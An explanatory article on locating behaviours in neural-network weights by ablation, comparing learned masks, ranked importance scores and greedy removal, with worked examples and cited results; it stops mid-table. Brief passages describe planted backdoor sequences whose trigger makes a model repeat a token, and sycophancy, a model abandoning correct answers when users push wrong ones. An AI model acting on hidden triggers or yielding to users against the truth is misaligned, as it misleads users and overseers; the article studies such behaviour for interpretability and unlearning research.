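# Finding the weights behind a neural network's behaviour: learned masks versus ranked importance scores

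## What it means to locate a behaviour in a network's weights

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets their values. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has billions of them, and everything the model can do depends on them, from conjugating a verb to reciting a page of a novel. Localisation is the attempt to find which weights produce a particular behaviour. The usual experiment is to set some weights to zero, run the network again and see what it can no longer do.

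Researchers want to locate behaviours for practical as well as scientific reasons. In their survey of the field, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate localising, which they treat as diagnosis, from steering, which acts on the parts identified by the diagnosis to change a model's output. Setting weights to zero can serve either purpose, as a test of which weights matter or as a way to remove something the model should not have learned, such as a stranger's phone number.

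### A model that recites

Memorised text is a good first case because anyone can check whether a model has recited it. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, produced nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when given its first few words.

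Their standard test takes a passage of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), gives the model the first 50 and computes the probability that it continues with exactly the other 50. This is the product of the probabilities of the 50 individual tokens, so a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would get the whole continuation right only about 0.5% of the time. For one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, an older Llama model with 30 billion weights gave the exact continuation a probability of 35%.

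A passage that a model recites from memory must be stored in its weights, because the model has nowhere else to keep it. The passage could depend on a thousand weights or be spread thinly across all 70 billion.

To locate a behaviour, researchers use two quantities from training, the loss and the gradient. The loss measures how badly a model predicts a piece of text. For a passage, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to it. A continuation with a probability of 35% has a loss of about 1.0, and one with a probability of 0.1% has a loss of about 6.9. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss changes when that weight changes slightly. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the gradient and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Localisation uses the same quantities to look for the weights that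 a recitation depends on.

Ablation means setting chosen weights to zero. A mask specifies which ones, with an entry of 1 for each weight to keep and 0 for each weight to remove. Multiplying each weight by its entry gives the edited network. Some researchers ablate whole neurons instead. A neuron in a language model has one row of weights that reads from the model's internal state and another that writes back to it, so deleting one neuron can remove thousands of weights, whereas a mask over single weights can remove them individually.

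The experiment also needs examples. The target set shows the behaviour to locate, here the memorised passages with their openings. The retain set shows what should survive, such as ordinary prose. (Work on "unlearning", the removal of specific knowledge from a trained model, usually calls the target set a forget set, as Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, do.)

The retain set matters because general damage to a model can also reduce how much memorised text it reproduces. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) compares two ways of removing attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another, from GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model of 2019. In one comparison, the model could still reproduce 473 memorised sequences after careful removal and 330 after random removal. But random removal also raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10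 to 147. Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty as roughly the number of equally likely next tokens, so lower is better, and at 147 the model had lost much of its ability to predict English text.

### The selection problem

With these pieces the task has a compact statement. Let $w$ be the list of $N$ weights and $m$ a mask of the same length. Write $L_T$ for the loss on the target set and $L_R$ for the loss on the retain set. The problem is then to find

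$$\max_{m \in \{0,1\}^N} L_T(m \odot w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i (1-m_i) = K, \quad L_R(m \odot w) \le L_R(w) + \varepsilon .$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. The goal is to remove exactly $K$ weights so that the recitation becomes as improbable as possible, while the loss on everything else rises by no more than a small allowance $\varepsilon$. Many methods replace the hard limit on this rise with a weighted sum that rewards making the recitation less probable and penalises increasing the loss on everything else.

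The formula doesn't fix $K$, so researchers try several values and keep the one that gives the best trade-off. The range can be very wide. In *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) tried removing between 0.001% and 30% of the weights with some of their methods.

Checking every possible mask is hopeless. Take a model with 8 billion weights and suppose that someone has already revealed that $K$ is 1,000. The number of candidate sets is

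$$\binom{8\times 10^9}{1000} \approx \frac{(8\times 10^9)^{1000}}{1000!} \approx \frac{10^{9903}}{10^{2568}} \approx 10^{7335}.$$

A computer that had tested a billion sets every second since the Big Bang would have got through fewer than $10^{27}$.

Theory gives little hope of an algorithm that finds the best mask while skipping nearly all the candidates, as clever algorithms often do for other large problems. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed the closely related problem of finding at most $u$ neurons whose removal changes a network's output on a given input. They proved it NP-complete, which puts it in a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general algorithm. They also proved that it is hard to approximate in every sense they considered, including finding a set close to the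 smallest possible size. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, a simple type of network that also forms part of every standard language model, and counted neurons, whereas the problem above counts weights. Their results also describe the worst case, so some trained networks could be easier. Still, every practical method is a heuristic that finds a good mask without guaranteeing the best one.

The formula also assumes that some modest $K$ will be enough. Sakarvadia and colleagues build on earlier findings that memorisation in neural networks is localisable. *Finding DoRI* (2025), a study of image generators called diffusion models, concludes instead that removing a subset of weights cannot rid those models of memorised pictures. Of two pruning methods in that study, NeMo selected no weights in three of the seven layers examined, while Wanda selected some in every layer. Image generators are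 built and trained differently from language models, so the finding doesn't settle the question for them, but it does mean that a small responsible set of weights can't be taken for granted.

### Two families of methods

Threshold-based methods give each weight an importance score that estimates the effect of removing it, then set the highest-scoring weights to zero. The score can come, for example, from the weight's gradient on the target set, or from its gradient and size together. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* to study compliance with harmful requests. They rank all the weights once for harmful responses and once for benign tasks, then remove the weights that rank near the top for harmful responses but not for benign tasks. The advantage of threshold-based methods is speed, since one forward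 and one backward pass through the network are enough to score every weight.

Optimisation-based methods train the mask while keeping the weights frozen at their original values. They start from an arbitrary mask, run the masked network on the target set, and adjust the mask by gradient descent to disrupt the recitation more, repeating this many times. Gradient descent relies on small adjustments, so these methods need a workaround for mask entries that can only be 0 or 1. Training the mask takes more computation than a single round of scoring, but it measures the loss with all the chosen weights missing together, whereas a one-off ranking estimates each weight's effect as if the others were still there.

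The terms "threshold-based" and "optimisation-based" come from Sakarvadia and colleagues, whose paper appeared at ICLR in 2025. In an appendix, they classify nine removal methods as threshold-based and two, both their own, as optimisation-based. They describe threshold-based methods as simple to implement and easy to interpret, but warn that they "may oversimplify how different model properties correspond to memorization". They say optimisation-based methods might be less interpretable but may pick up more nuanced information. This contrast is a proposed explanation for why learned masks might do better, and it needs its own evidence.

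The two families overlap more than their names suggest, so it is useful to ask how a method produces its ranking. Subnet, one of the two optimisation-based methods, also keeps a score for every weight and drops the top $K$ at each step, but it learns the scores through training, whereas a threshold-based method would compute them from a formula. Two of the nine threshold-based methods, Slimming and Hard Concrete, need several rounds of training before they can produce a ranking.

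Whether a method uses a retain set is separate from whether it learns a mask or ranks weights. Sakarvadia and colleagues call a method dual-objective if it tries to remove the memorised text and preserve other performance at the same time, and both learned masks and rankings include methods that are dual-objective and methods that are not. Comparing a learned mask that uses a retain set with a ranking that doesn't would therefore change two things at once, and either could explain the result.

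### Missed weights and over-removal

A method can fail either by leaving in place weights that support the behaviour (missed weights) or by removing weights that the behaviour does not need or that other behaviour depends on (over-removal).

A method can miss weights that support a behaviour and remove weights that don't, and it often makes both errors together rather than trading one for the other. In one of the tests by Sakarvadia and colleagues, a threshold-based method called Durable left a small language model still reproducing 93.5% of the sequences it was supposed to lose, while its perplexity rose from 63 to 190. A bad ranking can cause both errors. Suppose exactly 1,000 weights support a recitation and the method removes exactly 1,000. If 400 of the removed weights don't support the recitation, then 400 that do are left in place.

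If a weight supports both the recitation and ordinary English, any method will make an error, because removing the weight is over-removal and leaving it is a miss. Such sharing seems hard to avoid, even when training is designed to prevent it. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes an experiment that reserved some neurons during training and let repeated sequences, which a model tends to memorise, update only those neurons. Removing the reserved neurons afterwards should have done no harm, but the longer training went on, the more their removal worsened the model's predictions on text outside the training set.

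Counting either error accurately requires knowing which weights produce the behaviour, and nobody knows this for an ordinary model. The retain loss is at best a partial measure, because removing a bystander weight doesn't change it if no retain example uses that weight. Boglioni and colleagues point out that checking one method's selection against another's would measure only whether the two methods agree, and both might be wrong.

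Researchers can test a localisation method by planting a behaviour in known weights and checking whether the method finds them. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) did this in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* by writing new information into a small subset of a model's weights. Boglioni and colleagues did something similar at the level of single weights, in models of 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They took profiles of fictitious people, including phone numbers and email addresses, from an existing synthetic collection, divided them into groups, and let the text about each group update only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. The leading unlearning methods suppressed the planted facts in the models' outputs, but the weights they changed matched poorly with the weights that held the facts.

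### Necessary and sufficient sets

Suppose a method finds 1,000 weights, and removing them stops the model from reciting a passage. Saying that the passage is stored in those weights combines two claims that need different experiments. A set of weights is necessary for a behaviour if removing the set ends the behaviour, and sufficient if keeping only that set, with all other weights at zero, preserves it. The whole network trivially passes both tests, so the results are informative only when the set is small. Showing that a set is necessary is also of little use unless the model otherwise still works after the set is removed.

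Most weight-removal studies establish only the first claim, as Orgad and colleagues explicitly acknowledge. Removing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of a model's weights sharply reduced its harmful responses, but a model that kept only those weights collapsed. This is to be expected, because producing any sentence, harmful or memorised, takes general machinery for handling language, and any set of weights that was sufficient on its own would have to include that machinery.

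For this reason, tests of sufficiency usually limit what they switch off. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tests groups of neurons within chosen layers. To test whether a group is necessary, the procedure zeroes it and measures how far the model's next-token probabilities shift. To test whether the group is sufficient, the procedure zeroes the other neurons in those layers, except a few that are always active, and leaves the rest of the network alone. A further check zeroes the group along with those other neurons. If the prediction still does not change, the layers did not affect it, and any group would have looked sufficient.

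Research on circuits, small parts of a network that supposedly carry out a task by themselves, uses the term "completeness" for an idea close to necessity and "faithfulness" for one close to sufficiency. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) gives the usual definitions. A circuit is complete if ablating it hurts performance as much as ablating every component under study, and faithful if ablating everything outside it leaves performance intact.

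Necessary and sufficient sets can differ greatly in size. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the connections that models use to distinguish animate from inanimate things. Disrupting just the 20 top-ranked connections ruined performance in all four models tested, but the circuits that could do the task on their own were often large and spread out. The first result alone might suggest that a tiny module handles the task.

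Weights can also be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it. If a network held two complete copies of a passage, either would be enough to reproduce it, so an experimenter who removed one copy would see no change and might conclude that it played no part. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs mathematical cases of this kind, in which each of several components can produce the behaviour and removing any one of them doesn't stop it.

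Even a successful removal proves less than it appears to. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a toy network with six parts and two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. The network combines the parts' outputs by exclusive-or ($\oplus$), which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The first part computes $x_2$, the second and third compute $x_1$, the fourth and fifth compute $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and the sixth is always 0. Two equal outputs cancel, so the network outputs $x_2$.

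Removing the first part of the toy network leaves the output stuck at 0, so by the removal test that part is necessary for computing $x_2$. But the second and fourth parts also compute $x_2$ when kept by themselves. Adolfi and colleagues use a stricter definition of "necessary circuit", a set that shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit in the network, and the first part would not meet it. Setting weights to zero in a language model and checking whether a recitation stops tests only the weaker kind of necessity, which holds while the rest of the network stays unchanged.

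## Weights that act together

Threshold-based methods rank weights by scoring each one as if it were the only one removed, but then they remove hundreds or thousands at once. The main argument against these methods is that weights can affect the output jointly, and separate scores don't measure these joint effects.

### How the effects of removal combine

Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss for weight $w_i$, and let $H_{ij}$ be the rate at which that gradient changes when another weight, $w_j$, changes. The full table of these rates, called the Hessian, describes how the loss curves. Setting every weight in a set $S$ to zero shifts each one by $-w_i$, and if the shifts are small the loss changes by about

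$$\Delta L(S) \approx -\sum_{i\in S} w_i g_i \;+\; \frac12\sum_{i\in S} w_i^2 H_{ii} \;+\; \frac12\sum_{\substack{i,j\in S\\ i\neq j}} w_i w_j H_{ij}.$$

First-order importance scores come from the gradient sum on the left, and diagonal second-order scores come from the sum with $w_i^2$. Both sums give each weight its own score, so the weights can be ranked. The double sum on the right contains the interaction terms. The term for $w_i$ and $w_j$ counts only if both weights are removed, so it has no natural place in a ranking of single weights.

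The effect of removing a set of weights includes interaction terms, which a ranking of single weights leaves out, so the top $K$ weights need not be the best set of $K$.

That conclusion doesn't tell us how often or how badly rankings fail, or whether a learned mask would do better. But researchers who prefer learned masks do give it as a reason. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, object that a popular gradient-based ranking of a model's connections ignores which other connections are present. Miles and Mikolajczyk (2020), in *Cascaded channel pruning using hierarchical self-distillation*, trained their importance scores for image networks partly because some weights may matter only when others are switched on.

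### Redundant weights

Suppose a network has two weights, both equal to 1.5, and its output is $y=\min(1,\,w_1+w_2)$. The weights add up to 3, so the output is 1. Removing either weight leaves a sum of 1.5 and the output stays at 1, but removing both takes it to 0.

The two weights together produce the output, but testing either one alone doesn't reveal this. The gradients are zero because a small change to either weight leaves $y$ at 1. Deleting one weight and rerunning the network, which is slower but uses no approximation, also shows no effect. Even the interaction terms in the formula are zero, because the formula describes the loss only near the current weights, where the output is flat. An experimenter would have to remove both weights to see the output drop.

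A learned mask can miss them too. With mask entries $m_1$ and $m_2$, the output is $\min(1,\,1.5m_1+1.5m_2)$. If training starts with both entries at 1, the gradient for each entry is zero, so gradient descent lowers neither. In a soft mask, whose entries can take values between 0 and 1, the gradients become nonzero only once $m_1+m_2$ falls below two thirds. At 0.3 each, for example, the output is 0.9, and lowering either entry reduces it further. Something else has to bring the entries that low, such as a penalty for keeping weights or a random starting point.

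Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. Two stored copies of a passage would also cause it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that neurons can be redundant in the same way, but acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated such simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. When several components push towards the same output, their effects often add up, and each then has its own measurable effect.

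In a related pattern, removing one component leads another to compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that knocking out one attention layer makes another increase its effect, and raises the question of whether responsibility then lies with the original layer or with the parts that compensate. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found compensation after removing single attention heads from models of several families and sizes. The compensation varied a lot from prompt to prompt and did not fully restore the head's direct effect. Partial compensation makes a head look less important than it is, which is a milder failure than the zero scores in the two-weight example.

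### Weights that cancel

Suppose an output $y$ is the sum of three weights, 5, −5 and 1, each multiplied by an input of 1, so that $y=5-5+1=1$. A ranking by absolute score puts the 5 and the −5 first, but removing both leaves $y$ at 1 because they cancel. The output then comes entirely from the weight of 1, which the ranking put last.

The output here is a plain sum, so strictly speaking the weights don't interact, and the effects of removing them (−5, +5 and −1) also add up exactly. The mistake comes from taking absolute values, which discards the sign. Keeping the sign would put the 5 first, but removing it changes the output to −4, while removing the 1 changes it to 0. The 5 could be called responsible for the output of 1 because removing it has the larger effect, but so could the 1, because it is the only weight that gives the right output by itself.

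Contributions often cancel in real models. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, split each model's raw score for its predicted token into positive and negative contributions from neurons and from the individual channels of attention heads. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net total, compared with five times in the three-weight example. A single prediction rested on between 3,000 and 200,000 components when they were counted by absolute size, but on dozens when the same contributions were measured against the net total. In the model Oskin studied most closely, eight components were enough to produce the prediction with every other neuron and attention channel at that position set to zero. Eight random components failed to do so in all 115 attempts. Oskin's components are larger than single weights, but the results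 show how much the number of components that appear responsible can depend on how positive and negative contributions are counted.

When the loss is curved, weights that cancel each other truly interact. Suppose the weights 5 and −5 also serve a behaviour that should survive, with output $z=w_1+w_2$ and loss $z^2$. Since $z=0$, the loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Every first-order score on the retain set is therefore zero, so a method that spares weights with high retain scores will spare neither. If it then removes only the 5 because that weight has a high score on the target set, the retain loss rises from 0 to 25.

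Diagonal second-order scores do show that removing the 5 alone is harmful. Every entry of the Hessian is 2, so each weight scores $\tfrac12\cdot 25\cdot 2=25$. The two scores add up to a predicted loss increase of 50 for removing both weights, but the true change is 0, because diagonal scores leave out the interaction term, $5\cdot(-5)\cdot 2=-50$. These scores would therefore stop a method from removing the pair, even though doing so leaves the loss unchanged.

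### Choosing weights for their joint effect

In *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022) built a method around removals whose effects cancel out. They wanted to shrink image classifiers, so they looked for weights whose removal does the least harm, which corresponds to the retain-set half of the localisation problem. They had noticed that the crude rule of removing the smallest weights remained competitive with methods that estimate each weight's effect on the loss, and they conjectured that scoring weights one at a time held those methods back.

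Yu and colleagues assume that training has reached a minimum, so the gradient sum is zero, and that the removal is small enough for the rest of the formula to hold. They then look for the set of a given size with the smallest curvature term, including interactions between weights. Finding the best set exactly is infeasible for networks of realistic size, so they start with a set made up mostly of small weights and improve it by swaps, restoring one removed weight and removing another whenever the formula predicts a large enough gain.

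Adding a third weight to the retained task shows why swaps help. Let $w_3=1$ have its own loss, $(w_3-1)^2$, and suppose that two of the three weights must be removed. Removing either large weight alone raises the loss by 25, and removing $w_3$ alone raises it by 1. A ranking therefore removes $w_3$ and one of the large weights, which together raises the loss by 26. Restoring $w_3$ and removing the other large weight reduces that increase to 0.

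Yu and colleagues compared their choice of weights to remove with the smallest weights and with those chosen by WoodFisher, a leading second-order method that doesn't account for how removing one weight changes the effect of removing another. The figures below are accuracies in per cent, without adjusting the remaining weights.

| Network and task | Weights removed | Smallest weights | WoodFisher | Joint selection |
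|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLPNet, handwritten digits | 50% | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.9 |
| MLPNet, handwritten digits | 90% | 90.3 | 90.8 | 92.4 |
| MLPNet, handwritten digits | 98% | 32.3 | 34.6 | 66.6 |
| CIFARNet, small photographs | 95% | 17.6 | 14.8 | 32.6 |
| MobileNet, large photographs | 60% | 41.9 | 44.1 | 43.1 |

Joint selection made a large difference on the small networks when few weights remained, but almost no difference when half remained. On MobileNet, which has several million weights, it didn't beat WoodFisher at 60%. This may be because Yu and colleagues had to split MobileNet's Hessian into blocks to make the calculation manageable, which discards interactions between weights in different blocks.

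The Hessian's size is a serious obstacle, since a model with 8 billion weights would have a Hessian with $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries. Yu and colleagues avoid storing even the much smaller Hessians of their own networks by estimating the entries from gradients on a sample of the training data. Benbaki, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Fast as CHITA*, later found a way to account for joint effects that is faster and needs less memory. But *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) still describes choosing units jointly as intractable for large layers, because units that feed into the same later parts of a network interact.

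### Do interactions matter when few weights go?

Shrinking a network can mean removing most of its weights, but localisation usually removes only a tiny fraction. Defenders of rankings can therefore argue that the interaction terms may be too small to matter. They can also argue that the zero gradients in the examples are artificial, because real networks are seldom at an exact minimum of the loss.

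Training lowers the average loss over an enormous body of text. Even if that average were at a minimum, the gradient for one small set of passages would usually not be zero, so first-order scores on a target set should carry some information. *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026), by contrast, assumes a zero gradient on the grounds that training has already optimised the weights.

Gradient-based importance scores may be less informative for text that a model knows very well. For each token, the slope of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for the correct token has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to that token. A model that recites a 50-token continuation with a probability of 35% gives each correct token about 98% on average, so the slope is around 0.02, compared with nearly 1 for a very unlikely token. The importance scores then depend mostly on the few tokens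 that the model is least sure of. Gradient estimates can also overlook components that matter. In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two ways this happens in a fast estimate of the effect of replacing a component's activity.

The point about small numbers is harder to judge, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of weights. A set of 1,000 weights contains 499,500 pairs. Suppose each interaction is 1/500 as large as the effect of removing one weight. If all the interactions have the same sign, their total is about as large as all 1,000 separate effects combined. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically little more than the effect of removing one weight. The outcome depends on how the chosen weights are connected, and weights chosen for the same behaviour could well be connected more closely than average.

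Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, looked for the weights that make a model give up a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. In two models of 7 and 8 billion weights, they scored each weight once with a first-order formula, excluded the weights most important for other tasks, and set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights that remained to zero together. The models then gave in to users less often, even on new questions and phrasings, and did about as well as before on unrelated tasks such as reading comprehension and writing code.

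This is fairly good evidence that interactions don't always ruin a one-off ranking, but it doesn't show that the ranking found the best 1,000 weights. When Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection with fresh examples, 70–85% of the weights were the same, but that overlap can't rule out errors from ignoring interactions, because the score ignores them in every run. They acknowledge that weights with small scores may have a large joint effect and that weights with large scores may be partly redundant. They add that removing few weights doesn't guarantee small interactions, because the loss may curve sharply for the very weights the method selected.

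A more direct test is to remove parts one at a time, add up the effects, and compare the sum with the effect of removing all the parts together. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, ran this test on layers, the large blocks that a language model applies one after another. They divided each of four models into 14 to 20 groups of layers and tested every combination of up to six groups, or four in the largest model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects was 7% of the average joint effect with two groups removed and 25% with six. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the gap rose from 21% to 50%.

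Su and colleagues ranked groups by the damage done by removing each one alone, then removed the four lowest-ranked together. The resulting perplexity was 33% above the best possible in Qwen3-1.7B and 581% above it in Gemma-3-4B. Groups that can be removed individually with little damage tend to be near each other, and removing neighbours together does more damage than their separate scores suggest. Experts, the interchangeable sub-networks that some language models switch between, also interact substantially. In one such model, *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) reports that the average interaction between two experts is 33% of the average term for a single expert.

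Layers and experts contain millions of weights each, so these percentages don't carry over to a set of 1,000. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied much smaller parts. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and found that one or two neurons in each model accounted for just over half of the total effect on the answer. When they disturbed these core neurons by varying amounts, most of the 81 other small components they measured responded. Of the 81, 52 were counterweights, which pushed against the answer less as the signal from the core neurons weakened.

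In the models with two core neurons, disturbing both slightly shifted the other components by more than the sum of the shifts from disturbing each one alone. So interactions can appear after disturbing just two neurons in a model that has hundreds of thousands. It is unclear how common this is, because Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components for their links to words about truth and falsehood. Each neuron also has thousands of weights, so removing a few scattered weights may have a smaller effect than disturbing a whole neuron.

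Adding interaction terms to the ranking seems the obvious remedy, and it doesn't require computing the whole Hessian. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes scoring all of a model's attention heads with little compute, flagging the unreliable estimates, and computing a second-order correction only for those.

But including interactions between pairs while leaving out those among larger groups can be worse than ignoring interactions altogether. Suppose that removing any one of four layers raises a model's loss by 5, and that removing more of them does no further harm. Each pair's interaction is its joint effect minus the two separate effects, or $5-5-5=-5$. Adding the four separate effects and six pair interactions gives $20-30=-10$, which predicts that removing all four layers would lower the loss by 10, when it would actually raise it by 5. Su and colleagues found the same problem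 in real models. The sets that looked best when they counted only separate effects and pairs were between 189 and 226,000 times worse than the true optimum.

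## Greedy removal, one weight at a time

Greedy removal can account for interactions between weights without calculating each interaction separately. It removes the top-scoring weight, recomputes every score on the remaining network, and repeats. It chooses each weight using only the current scores and never restores a weight it has removed.

### What recomputing repairs

Suppose a method has removed $w_j$. The gradient for another weight, $w_i$, then changes from $g_i$ to about $g_i - w_jH_{ij}$, and the first-order estimate of the effect of removing $w_i$ becomes

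$$-w_i g_i + w_i w_j H_{ij}.$$

The second term is the interaction between the two weights, which a one-off ranking leaves out. After 100 removals, a fresh gradient reflects the interactions between $w_i$ and all 100 missing weights. It also reflects interactions among larger groups, because it is the exact slope of the loss for the damaged network. In the earlier example where 5 and −5 cancel in a task that should survive, both weights start with a first-order score of zero. After the 5 is removed, a fresh score for the −5 correctly shows that removing it too would lower the loss.

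The price is one gradient calculation for every removed weight, where a one-off ranking needs only one in total.

Researchers used a similar loop years earlier to shrink networks. Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, removed the smallest weights from image classifiers, retrained the rest, and repeated, calling each round a greedy search. On AlexNet, a classifier with 61 million weights, repeating the cycle shrank the network ninefold without losing accuracy, compared with fivefold for a single round. Removed weights never came back, but retraining let the remaining weights make up for bad choices. Localisation can't use retraining this way, because it would change the weights under study.

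### What it cannot repair

Suppose a model stops reciting a passage once its loss has risen by 10. Removing weight A raises the loss by 3, whichever other weights are removed. Removing B or C alone raises it by 2, but removing both raises it by 10, so B and C are the best pair to remove. Greedy removal takes A first because A raises the loss most on its own, and then takes B or C, which raises the loss by only 5 in total.

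Each step evaluates only the next removal, so the joint effect of removing B and C doesn't show until one of them is gone. By then, one of the two removals has already been used on A. A method that could restore weights would put A back and remove the other member of the pair.

The stopping point, which the user has to set, determines which error the method makes. With a limit of two weights, it misses B or C and the recitation continues. If it continues until the recitation stops, it removes all three weights, although removing A was unnecessary. When two weights are fully redundant, gradient scores may never pick out either one, so recomputing the scores doesn't help.

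### Removing neurons until a prediction flips

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) used greedy removal to find how many neurons an image classifier needs to remember a single training picture. They trained a ResNet-9 network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after changing 10% of the labels to wrong ones. If the network has learned to call a particular photograph of a ship a frog, it must have memorised that example, because nothing in the picture supports the label.

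They ran the search on 1,000 mislabelled pictures and 1,000 clean ones. For each picture, they subtracted the average loss on a random batch of training pictures from the loss on that picture, and used the gradient of this difference to choose a neuron. They set the neuron's output to zero and repeated the process until the network changed its prediction. In convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, they counted each channel, the complete output of one filter, as a neuron.

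Image classifiers can change their answer after tiny, meaningless changes to the input, and a gradient search might exploit that weakness. To guard against this, the researchers averaged the network's output over five noisy versions of each picture. They also averaged each count over about 30 random runs.

Flipping a prediction required removing an average of 5.1 neurons for mislabelled pictures and 15.7 for clean ones. More than 90% of the memorised examples needed fewer than ten removals. The number of neurons removed could be used to detect wrong labels with an AUC of 0.89, meaning that a randomly chosen mislabelled picture would have a lower count than a randomly chosen clean one about 89% of the time.

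These counts are upper limits on the smallest number needed, since a greedy search can overlook a smaller set. The gap between 5.1 and 15.7 may have more than one cause. What a network has learned about ships in general works against the prediction when it has memorised a ship as a frog, but not when the ship is correctly labelled. A little damage to the memory may therefore be enough to flip the prediction for the mislabelled ship.

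Maini and colleagues also found that removing the neurons picked out for a mislabelled picture left accuracy on the other training pictures 10% higher than removing those picked out for a clean one. That fits the idea that memorisation uses neurons that do little else. But the search removed only a third as many neurons for the mislabelled pictures, and removing fewer neurons would probably do less damage anyway.

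Another of their experiments complicates the claim that the critical neurons store the memory. They reset one layer at a time to its untrained values and retrained only that layer, using only correctly labelled pictures. For most layers, the network then gave nearly all the mislabelled pictures their wrong labels again, so the other layers must already have held the information. Yet the greedy search had picked critical neurons from several layers, so some of them may pass on information stored elsewhere.

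### From neurons to single weights

Sakarvadia and colleagues adapted this search to single weights in language models, under the name Greedy. It is the only one of their nine threshold-based methods with a dual objective. The procedure shuffles memorised sequences together with other sequences and divides them into batches. For each batch, it multiplies the loss on memorised sequences by −1 and the loss on the others by +1, then computes the gradient of the combined loss. It sets the weight with the largest absolute gradient to zero and moves on to the next batch with the edited network. The score for each weight is therefore

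$$s_i=\left|\frac{\partial L_R}{\partial w_i}-\frac{\partial L_T}{\partial w_i}\right|,$$

where $L_T$ is the loss on the memorised sequences in the batch and $L_R$ is the loss on the rest.

The subtraction is meant to keep weights that matter equally to recitation and to ordinary text. The two gradients of such a weight cancel, so its score is zero and it isn't removed. But the score leaves out the size of the weight and the sign of the weight times its gradient, which both affect what removal does. To first order, setting $w_i$ to zero changes a loss by $-w_i$ times the gradient of that loss with respect to $w_i$. The table shows five invented weights.

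| Weight | Value | Gradient of $L_R$ | Gradient of $L_T$ | Greedy score | Change in $L_R$ if removed | Change in $L_T$ if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost zero already | 0.01 | 0 | −4 | 4 | 0 | +0.04 |
| Supports only ordinary text | 0.5 | −3 | 0 | 3 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Works against the recitation | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | −1.25 |
| Supports only the recitation | 0.5 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
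| Supports both equally | 0.5 | −3 | −3 | 0 | +1.5 | +1.5 |

The best weight to remove is the one that supports only the recitation, but greedy removal reaches it fourth. The first removal achieves almost nothing, the second damages ordinary text, and the third strengthens the recitation. Ranking the weights by the change in $L_T$ minus the change in $L_R$ would put the best weight first and would need no extra gradients.

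The formula Maini and colleagues print keeps the sign of the gradient but leaves out the weight's value, so the sign doesn't show whether removing the weight raises or lowers the loss. When the gradient is positive, removing a positive weight lowers the loss and removing a negative weight raises it.

The weights that a language model uses only for ordinary text may be the biggest problem. Gradients are usually small on text that the model recites with near certainty. Ordinary text is much less predictable, so its gradients in any one batch can be large, although they partly cancel over many batches. The score may then depend mainly on $L_R$, and taking the absolute value would make the method remove weights the model needs for ordinary text.

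### Results in language models

Sakarvadia and colleagues tested Greedy on small models with planted sequences and on two models from Pythia, a family of openly released language models. For the Pythia models, they used text the models had memorised in ordinary training. The small maths model has 814,000 weights and continues number sequences in which each term is a fixed multiple of the last, reduced to a remainder to keep the numbers small. The small language model has 7.2 million weights and was trained on Wikipedia.

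The planted sequences are of two kinds. "Noise" sequences contain random alterations that the model has to memorise individually. In "backdoor" sequences, a trigger makes the model repeat one fixed token. The results for the small models are averages over three training runs.

| Model and text | Recited before (%) | Recited after (%) | Performance before | Performance after | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
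| Maths, noise | 34.73 | 5.98 | 96.98% accuracy | 95.88% accuracy | 17 |
| Maths, backdoor | 99.50 | 98.56 | 96.97% accuracy | 96.74% accuracy | 18 |
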